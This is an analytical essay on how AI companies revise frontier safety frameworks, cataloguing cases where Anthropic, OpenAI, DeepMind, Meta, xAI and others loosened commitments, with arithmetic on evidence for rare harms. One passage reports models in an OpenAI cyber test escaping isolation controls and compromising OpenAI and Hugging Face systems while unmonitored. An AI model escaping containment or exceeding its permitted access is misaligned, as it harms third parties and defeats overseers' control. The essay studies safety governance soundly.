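# What evidence should be needed to loosen an AI safety commitment, compared with tightening one

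## How AI companies commit to safeguards, and what counts as loosening

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks most often cover help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. METR, an evaluation organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, counted twelve companies that had published theirs by December 2025.

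The companies write and revise these documents themselves. A revision may add a test or safeguard, remove one, or raise the level of danger at which one applies. People who follow the field disagree about whether a company should need stronger evidence to weaken a commitment than to strengthen one.

### The if-then form

Most of the important commitments are conditional. The company tests a model for a dangerous capability and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which that capability becomes a serious risk. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add a safeguard, which may be a filter on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, or better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the safeguard is not ready, the company must usually hold back the release, and in the most serious cases stop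 developing the model.

Not every framework has all of these parts. In METR's survey, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had some provision for updating the document.

This form of commitment lets a company promise expensive measures without paying for them until they are necessary. It also makes the test very important, because a model that the company wrongly clears gets none of the extra safeguards. For this reason, seven of the twelve companies also commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

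OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

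OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused about two weeks of the training that prepares a model for deployment. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

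### Three frameworks and their versions

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered standards of protection that become stricter as a model's capabilities increase. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needs both ASL-3 standards, one for security and one for deployment. In 2024, Anthropic described its plans for the deployment standard as four layers (Anthropic, 2026): access controls, filters that read questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and fixing ways users get around the other layers.

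*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety policies, quotes a commitment in the first version of Anthropic's policy to pause training or delay release whenever the company's ability to scale up its models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping its unilateral pause commitments and adding regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals.

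OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also studies a second list of capabilities that it does not yet track in this way, so its commitments on a given danger depend partly on which list the danger is on.

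Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need for each. Version 3.0 has separate sets of levels for misuse by people, machine-learning research, and misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own aims.

The table gives the dated versions of these three frameworks and those of Meta and xAI.

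| Company | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 September 2023<br>2.0: 15 October 2024<br>2.1: 31 March 2025<br>2.2: 14 May 2025<br>3.0: 24 February 2026<br>3.1: 2 April 2026<br>3.2: 29 April 2026<br>3.3: 26 May 2026<br>3.4: 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 December 2023<br>2: 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: 17 May 2024<br>2.0: 4 February 2025<br>3.0: 22 September 2025<br>3.1: 17 April 2026 |
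| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; from version 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1: 3 February 2025<br>2: 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, later renamed | Drafts: 10 and 20 February 2025<br>20 August 2025<br>30 December 2025<br>30 June 2026 |

The dates for DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from Zhu, who assembled the collection by September 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. OpenAI's entry may soon get longer, as Constantin reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. No replacement had appeared by early December.

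Even a complete list of versions would miss some changes, because companies sometimes alter a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such files across all the companies, each replaced under the same label or at the same address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but some were not.

Companies also publish companion documents. Anthropic has its roadmap and a separate compliance framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. A company can therefore move a commitment from one document to another.

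### Six ways to loosen one commitment

Suppose a company has published the following (the example is invented):

> Before we use a new model internally or release it, we will test whether it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. An outside evaluator will repeat the test. If the model succeeds in more than one attempt in twenty, we will not use or release it until we have a working system that detects and blocks such attacks.

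Here are six edits, each of which loosens it.

| What changes | The new wording |
|---|---|
| The threshold rises | "more than five attempts in twenty" |
| The scope narrows | "Before we offer a new model to the public" |
| The verb weakens | "we aim to test" |
| The consequence softens | "we will take the result into account when we decide on release" |
| The outside check goes | The sentence about the evaluator disappears |
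| The commitment moves | The whole passage now stands in a list of goals, or of advice to the industry |

The first edit is easy to spot because both versions contain a number. If the company had instead replaced "more than one attempt in twenty" with "reliably", outsiders could tell that it had more discretion, but not whether the threshold had gone up.

The strength of a commitment depends partly on its verb, and Zhu sorts these verbs into four levels. The strongest are "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice ("we test"). Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu reads a list that opens with "including" as fixing what the commitment covers, so dropping an item changes the commitment, whereas a list that opens with "such as" only gives examples, and an item can be dropped without changing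 the rule.

The last edit in the table is the most ambiguous because its effect depends on where the commitment is moved. Some companion documents exist to satisfy a law, while others list goals. For example, one goal on Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would perform as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 2027 and only "moderate confidence" in success. The company finished early, in October 2026, but missing the goal would not have broken a commitment. Turning a commitment into a goal therefore counts as loosening.

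A company can loosen a commitment in ways other than these six, such as by testing less often or publishing less of what it finds. It can also loosen and tighten at the same time, for example by raising the threshold to five in twenty and adding a second outside evaluator. Zhu counts a commitment that changes in both directions as weakened. Some rule is necessary for such cases, but this one raises the count of loosenings.

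"Loosening" describes the direction of a change, not whether the change is good. If the company chose its threshold of one in twenty as a guess, and later learned that models at that level could do no serious damage, five in twenty might be a better threshold, but the change would still be a loosening. The dispute is over what the company should have to show before making such a change.

### Changing the text and switching off the safeguard

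All six edits change what the company has promised. A company can also leave every word alone and lower a safeguard that is running.

OpenAI reduced some safeguards in internal tests to measure what its models could do in a cyberattack. Many evaluators would accept its reason, which was that testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. By Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI did not need a new version of its Preparedness Framework to run the tests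 this way.

Conversely, a company can drop a commitment but continue the practice. When Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy, it said it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require a pause. That may well be true, and it means that weaker wording does not prove weaker protection. But outsiders cannot rely on a voluntary pause in the same way as one the company has promised.

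The two sorts of loosening call for different evidence. A company that switches off a filter for one test needs to know about one model in one setting, and it can switch the filter back on afterwards. Rewriting the commitment requires knowledge of every model it would have covered, including some not yet trained. In an intermediate case, a company writes the permission in advance, as OpenAI did when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them. The company can then lower a safeguard without changing the text again.

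### Two asymmetries

People who say that loosening a safeguard needs stronger evidence than keeping it may mean either of two principles, which are easy to confuse but have different consequences.

One principle requires less proof that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, so when test results are unclear, the company acts as though the danger were real. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August follows this principle. The company had not yet established that Astra was Critical, but it slowed down because it could not rule that out. Anthropic took a milder step in the same direction in February 2026. It had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage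 its work.

The other principle requires more evidence to change the current arrangement than to keep it, whatever the arrangement is. The usual reasons apply to rules in general, not specifically to AI: change takes time and resources, other people have made plans around the existing rule, and whoever wrote it may have known something that the people changing it do not.

The evidence about the invented commitment might be middling, with most attempts to break into the network failing, a few coming close, and the testers disagreeing about what that means. If the blocking system is already running and the company wants to remove it, both principles require it to leave the system on. If the company has never had such a system and is deciding whether to add one, the principles lead to different decisions. It should add the system under the principle about danger, since nobody has shown that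 the model is safe, but not under the principle about the present arrangement, since nobody has made a strong enough case for change.

To learn which principle a person holds, it helps to ask what evidence they would want for adding a safeguard as well as for removing one, because both principles call for strong evidence before removal. Someone who would accept weak evidence for adding a safeguard is relying on the asymmetry between danger and safety. If they want strong evidence for both changes, they are defending the present arrangement and have so far given no reason to treat loosening more strictly than tightening. A person can hold both principles, but the two conflict whenever someone proposes a new safeguard.

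Another difficulty with the principle about the present arrangement is that the arrangement can change overnight. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, through a system that Constantin reports adds about 20% to the computing required. A defender of the present arrangement would have asked OpenAI to justify the extra computing the day before, and to justify removing the monitoring the day after. If the evidence about Astra had been the same on both days, the principle about danger and safety would have led to the same answer each time.

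## Recorded cases of loosening and the reasons given

Between October 2024 and July 2026, AI companies loosened commitments in all six ways set out above. They explained some changes in public, mentioned others without describing them fully, and left the rest out of their announcements. The reasons they gave were usually arguments about how harm would occur, or lessons from trying to follow the old rule. The only case in which a company published figures on how often the harm occurred concerned ChatGPT and mental health.

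Much of the old and new wording below comes from Zhu, who compared successive versions one commitment at a time and searched each company's own account of the revision for any mention of the change. Zhu counts a change as unmentioned even if an employee explained it in an interview or a personal post.

### Announced with reasons

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic also aimed for a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still well short of the dangerous level. It set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

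Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints. It said that the three-month interval had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to determine how large the margin should be. On its website, Anthropic added that it had already fallen short of both requirements. It had finished its most recent tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

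A year of working under the old rule is better evidence than most companies have offered for a loosening, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its own failures. But that year mainly showed how burdensome the rule was. A six-month interval gives a model more time to cross a threshold unnoticed, and the changelog includes no evidence of how likely that is.

The same revision removed a trigger. Under version 1.0, a model would have needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test further and speed up its preparations. (It also added a threshold for AI research, which was a tightening.) Anthropic wrote that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog included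 no analysis to support this belief, though a finding that the danger is smaller than expected would be the most direct reason to loosen a safeguard.

Seven months later, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by rewriting a footnote. The standard covers theft of the model's weights by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reduced the promise to "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

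The size of this change depends on an unusual definition. The new footnote defines a basic insider as someone with no access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. An employee who can request access therefore counts as sophisticated, even without any special skill.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and published a redline showing every edit, which it had not done for earlier versions. It also gave an argument for each danger the standard was meant to address. On biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using the model without its safeguards. It thought they were more likely to do this through a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating the safeguards that works on almost any request, than through a stolen copy. On automated AI research, it worried about a model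 sabotaging the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

The argument is reasonable but omits that outside criminals, whom the standard still covered, often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic wrote that "relatively small" numbers of employees might be capable of stealing a model, but it didn't say how many could request access, and whether the revision was minor depends on that number.

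The timing also attracted attention, because Anthropic announced its first use of the standard eight days after narrowing it. On 22 May, the company said it had activated ASL-3 protections for its new model Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision as a precaution, since the company was not sure the model needed the protections.

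Anthropic did not explain the timing of the change in its changelog. The company may have found that its security would not meet the old footnote, or its staff may have looked closely at the footnote only when they had to implement it and concluded that it was too strict. An independent assessment of Anthropic's security against the old wording would have distinguished between these explanations.

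The largest announced loosening came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that required the ASL-3 security standard and had not yet met that standard, it would pause training any model at least as capable and, as a last resort, delete the weights. Version 3.0 removed both commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

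Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a company that stops alone may leave the world no safer, and that Anthropic could not meet the highest standards without help from governments. It also reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

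This account is candid about how little the tests could settle, and it supports the claim that the old thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic did not offer a lower estimate of the danger, and the account would not support one. The company feared a situation in which one developer pauses while others with weak protections press ahead. It loosened the commitment in advance, acknowledging that this situation "has not yet arisen".

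In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected most revisions to be incremental. It could envisage "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up its models so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then act only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible. In 2026, it presented a public case but did not claim there was an emergency.

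Some later changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This made the reports more credible but did not restore the pause.

OpenAI's main announced loosening was to stop tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, tracked this risk, and version 2 dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through the document that describes how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

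OpenAI's reason concerned the framework's purpose. A list of risks that could kill thousands of people may not be the best place for political manipulation, and OpenAI kept some protection elsewhere. But none of the other measures makes a model's release depend on a test of how persuasive it is, so the company gave up the if-then form of the commitment. Anthropic later moved in the opposite direction. In March 2026, it introduced early risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

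### Announced in part

In 2023, Anthropic described the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards in some detail and left the higher levels for later. To avoid being caught unprepared, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", meaning that it would write tests for the warning signs of ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3.

Version 2.1 dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. Anthropic stated the change in the policy's changelog and argued that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded the safeguards. On its website, however, Anthropic described the revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

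On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had reached that level without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

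That was true, but only part of what the company had promised. Anthropic had described the level of weapons capability it expected to require ASL-4, but it had left the content of the safeguards to "a future update" and had not published the warning-sign tests. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the board must approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

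ASL-4 was still largely undefined in February 2026, when Anthropic abandoned the idea of fixed lists of controls for future levels as "overly rigid". The original promise to write the next standard early was useful because it did not allow the company to wait until it knew what its next model could do, and how much the safeguards would cost, before deciding what to require. The replacement does not prevent this.

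Google DeepMind presented its most notable loosening as an improvement. It changed its framework's threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, a model reaches that level only if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In the accompanying post, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

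Zhu considers the loss of the number a weakening that DeepMind only partly announced, because the post mentioned the definitions but didn't say what had happened to this one. The "2x" figure showed outsiders roughly what "substantially" meant, and the years gave them a baseline, though DeepMind could fairly answer that the figure was only an example. Five months later, Anthropic chose a similar measure for its own threshold, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

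The removal of the word "can" may matter more than the removal of the number. Under the old text, a model could reach the threshold through its capabilities alone. Read literally, the new text is satisfied only after somebody has used the model and research has accelerated. A company that relied on this reading would learn that it needed the safeguards only after the acceleration they were meant to precede.

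The same revision weakened a rule about safety cases, the written arguments that a model's safeguards are adequate. DeepMind had said it "will" update a safety case through red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, but now says it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who must approve a decision.

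Microsoft disclosed a change to its framework without saying that it was a loosening. In the first version, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the framework every six months. In the version of February 2026, it promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft may have been referring to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year. If so, it reduced its commitment to the minimum in the code.

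Meta was clearer about a more important change. In its 2025 framework, the heading for a model with "high" risk was "Do not release". In version 2, dated 7 April 2026, Meta changed the heading to "Deploy with mitigations". It recorded the change in its changelog but gave no reason in that entry.

The change is smaller than the headings suggest. Under the 2025 text, Meta already had to reduce the risk to moderate, which implied that it could release the model once it had done so. The 2026 text still forbids release unless Meta has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is a more explicit standard of evidence than before. But the default has weakened, because Meta used to start from a refusal and now starts from a plan to deploy. Zhu therefore records the change as both a tightening and a loosening.

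Naver, a South Korean internet company, had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In July 2026, it reported in a press release that it had replaced this "single performance-based criterion" with separate criteria for context, use and impact. The new criteria may fit the risks better, since a small model in a hospital can do more harm than a large one in a game, but they are much harder for an outsider to check.

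### Left out of the company's account

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the company's new policy to the British government in 2023, says that perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" is the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever safety procedures fall behind.

Version 2.0 changed the promise in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. For a model already in use, these measures could include blocking some of its answers, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, or making the monitoring more sensitive.

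Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Anthropic emphasized continuity, writing in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that "as before, we maintain our core commitment" to have adequate safeguards before training or deploying a model.

Anthropic's description of its core commitment as unchanged has some merit. Interim measures had to be as good as the standard they replaced, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 still required the company to pause training in some circumstances if its security was inadequate. But Anthropic had made the pause a fallback rather than the expected response, and it wrote in those versions that its strongest restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It also let two of its own officers judge whether a substitute was equivalent. Readers could not have learned of these changes from the announcement. By the time version 3.0 removed the commitment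 to a unilateral pause in 2026, that commitment was already weaker than the one Anthropic had made in 2023.

An outside comparison, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, identifies another narrowing in version 2.0. The 2023 policy was about "containment", which covers both a model escaping and a person stealing it, while the new one covered only security against theft. The comparison adds that the old policy contained little about escape at ASL-3, so the practical loss at that level was small.

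Even version 3.0, with its long public explanation, contained changes that Anthropic did not mention. The previous version had committed the company to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, even though the company did not yet know where to set the thresholds. The only entry was cyber operations, and Anthropic promised to test models for that capability. Version 3.0 dropped the list, and its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic may have continued the tests, but the policy no longer required them. The company's argument that it could not pause alone does not explain this change, because it could keep a list whatever its rivals did.

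Anthropic also removed detailed plans for security audits from the policy. The plans had included periodic attacks by expert testers and sampling the security controls to see whether they worked. The nearest equivalent is now in a separate compliance framework, where the company says it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu found nothing in the announcement connecting the two documents.

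OpenAI published a twelve-item changelog with its April 2025 revision. One item disclosed that OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. The changelog omits two other changes. In the first version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models so that outsiders could test them more deeply. Only a clause on third-party evaluation, which OpenAI may use at its discretion, remains in version 2.

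The other omission is a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from existing ones. OpenAI may train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), train a model further on new material (fine-tuning), or store a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run (quantisation). Under the footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

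This is sensible for distillation and quantisation, which usually produce a model no more capable than the original. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, because further training can give a model new skills. At the time, Anthropic treated six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements as enough reason for a full new round of tests. OpenAI may have had good grounds for its exemption, and "ordinarily" allows exceptions, but the changelog should have explained those grounds.

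xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has revised its framework several times without publishing any account of the changes. In its draft of February 2025, it committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards to see whether they held. In the version of 20 August 2025, the corresponding commitment no longer requires outsiders. Without an explanation, it is impossible to say whether xAI found external testers unhelpful, too expensive or merely inconvenient.

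In its June 2026 revision, xAI removed a numerical condition for deployment, "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model lies when it has an incentive to. xAI had also planned to add thresholds for other tests. In the new version, xAI says it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin of security, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The old rule was poor because a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still qualify for release. A company with better evidence about dishonesty could have made a strong case for replacing it. The new wording may be stricter in practice, but it depends on the company's own judgement of what is acceptable, whereas anyone could have run the old test and caught xAI breaking its rule.

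Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025 and had changed the text by 28 March without changing the version number. Zhu found two material differences. The trigger for withholding a model now referred to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome". The framework's scope was also narrower. The original applied to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, but Meta had deleted the words "match or", so it could release a model that only matched those capabilities without the framework applying.

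### A safeguard in use: ChatGPT and mental health

The cases so far all concern the text of a framework, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed loosening a safeguard already running in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The company had made ChatGPT more restrictive after reports that it had reinforced some people's delusions or suicidal thoughts. On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He added that verified adults would be able to get erotic content from December.

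Altman offered no data with the post. The next day, after a strong public reaction, he wrote that OpenAI was not loosening any policy related to mental health and would treat users in crisis differently from everyone else. By this account, the company was only removing limits on people who had never needed them. That would still be a loosening, because the limits had covered everyone. It would be safe only if OpenAI could reliably tell which users were vulnerable.

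On 27 October, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that meant more than half a million people in the first group and more than a million in the second. The company had worked with over 170 mental-health clinicians to improve the model's answers, and reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65% to 80% less often in these areas.

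Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, responded in the *New York Times* the next day. He argued that the public deserved more than the company's word that it had solved the problem, and asked OpenAI for proof. He welcomed the new figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given no earlier ones for comparison, and he wanted the company to report such figures on a regular schedule.

He identified the main gap in the evidence. A single estimate of how many users are in distress cannot show whether the problem is getting better. The improvement in the model's answers is more relevant because it comes from comparing two models, but OpenAI measured it by its own standards while the restrictions were in place. To justify relaxing them, the company needed to know what would happen to vulnerable users afterwards. It could have tried the change on a small group first and published the results.

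OpenAI did not release the promised adult content in December. It moved the date to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on its method for estimating users' ages. Delaying a new feature does little harm, and this delay gave OpenAI time to collect the comparison that Adler had asked for.

### The cases compared

| Date | Company | Before | After | Announced? | Reason or evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
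| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every three months, with a sixfold margin | Every six months, with informal estimates | Yes | A year's experience of the old rule |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-copying ability triggers ASL-3 | It triggers more tests and faster preparation | Yes | A changed belief about the danger |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Pause or delay if safeguards fall behind | Equivalent interim measures come first | No | None |
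| By March 2025 | Meta | Framework covers models that match or exceed the best | Only models that exceed them | No | None |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Review all thresholds at each upgrade | In the changelog, but not in the website summary | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other policies deal with it | Yes | Argument about the framework's purpose |
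| April 2025 | OpenAI | Continued access for researchers and governments | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No | None |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No stated exemption for derived models | Ordinarily no extra measures if the original was below High | No | None |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard covers most insiders | Covers only those who cannot get access to weight systems | Yes, as "minor" | Argument that theft adds little to the main risks |
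| August 2025 | xAI | Outsiders test the safeguards | No requirement for outsiders | No | None |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Model "can or has been used" to speed up progress, "e.g. 2x" | "Has been used", with no number | In part, as "sharpened" | None for this change |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT restricted for all users | Plan to relax the limits for most | Yes | Prevalence estimates and tests of the model's answers, published later |
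| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause training if security is inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Yes | Rivals, unclear tests and slow governments |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Keep a list of further risks, including cyber operations | No list | No | None |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve | In part, without the direction | Alignment with regulation |
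| April 2026 | Meta | High risk: "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes | None in the changelog entry |
| June 2026 | xAI | Dishonesty below one in two on a named test | Company judges whether each risk is acceptable | No | None |
| July 2026 | Naver | Evaluate quarterly, or after a sixfold improvement | Separate criteria for context, use and impact | Yes | Replacement of a single criterion |

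## The case for demanding stronger evidence to loosen

When the companies in these cases gave reasons for loosening a commitment, they rarely estimated how much risk the change would add. The argument for a stricter standard can start from that omission. A safeguard usually imposes a small burden every time somebody uses the model, while the harm it prevents is rare and very large. A couple of bad test results are enough to make people suspect a rare harm, but showing that the harm is absent takes a great deal of testing.

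### The arithmetic of rare harms

Let *r* be the chance that one use of a model causes serious harm when the safeguard is missing, *L* the loss from that harm, and *C* the cost of the safeguard per use, including delays and wrongly refused requests. Without the safeguard, the average loss per use is *r* × *L*. If the safeguard prevents the harm completely, it is worth having when *r* × *L* exceeds *C*, or in other words when *r* exceeds *C*/*L*. (If it prevents only half the harm, the cut-off doubles.)

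Suppose the loss is a thousand times the cost, so *C*/*L* is 0.001, and the company's testers suspect that *r* is 0.01, ten times the cut-off. If they see a one-in-five chance that *r* is 0.01 and think it is otherwise zero, the average is 0.002, which still justifies the safeguard. The company should do without the safeguard only if the testers put the chance below one in ten.

Now suppose the safeguard is running and the company wants to remove it. It tests the model without the safeguard *n* times, and the harm never appears. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that *r* is below 0.001, the company needs so many trials that a model with a rate of exactly 0.001 would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

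(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(0.999) ≤ ln(0.05). The right-hand side is about −3 and ln(0.999) is about −0.001, so *n* must be at least 3/0.001, or about 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the answer is close to three divided by the rate. A single harmful result would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

It can take much less testing to show that the model is too dangerous. If *r* were 0.001, the chance of two or more harmful results in 100 trials would be under half of one per cent, so two would be enough to reject the claim that the model is below the cut-off. Both conclusions use the same 95% standard, and the imbalance comes from the rarity of the harm. It grows with the stakes. If the loss is a million times the cost, the company needs three million clean trials.

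The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. These requirements are demanding, and real tests may not be able to meet them.

The figure of 3,000 is more cautious than the cost comparison requires. That comparison uses the average estimate of *r*, and someone who began by treating every value of *r* as equally likely would have an average estimate below 0.001 after about 1,000 clean trials. The other 2,000 trials add confidence, but a person who insists on them needs a further reason, such as a special aversion to catastrophe or a suspicion that the trials make the model look safer than it is.

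When its biology tests gave unclear results, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, which is roughly consistent with the arithmetic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the February 2026 revision, says this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Suspicion was enough for Anthropic to protect its own model, but it did not persuade other companies to accept the same burden.

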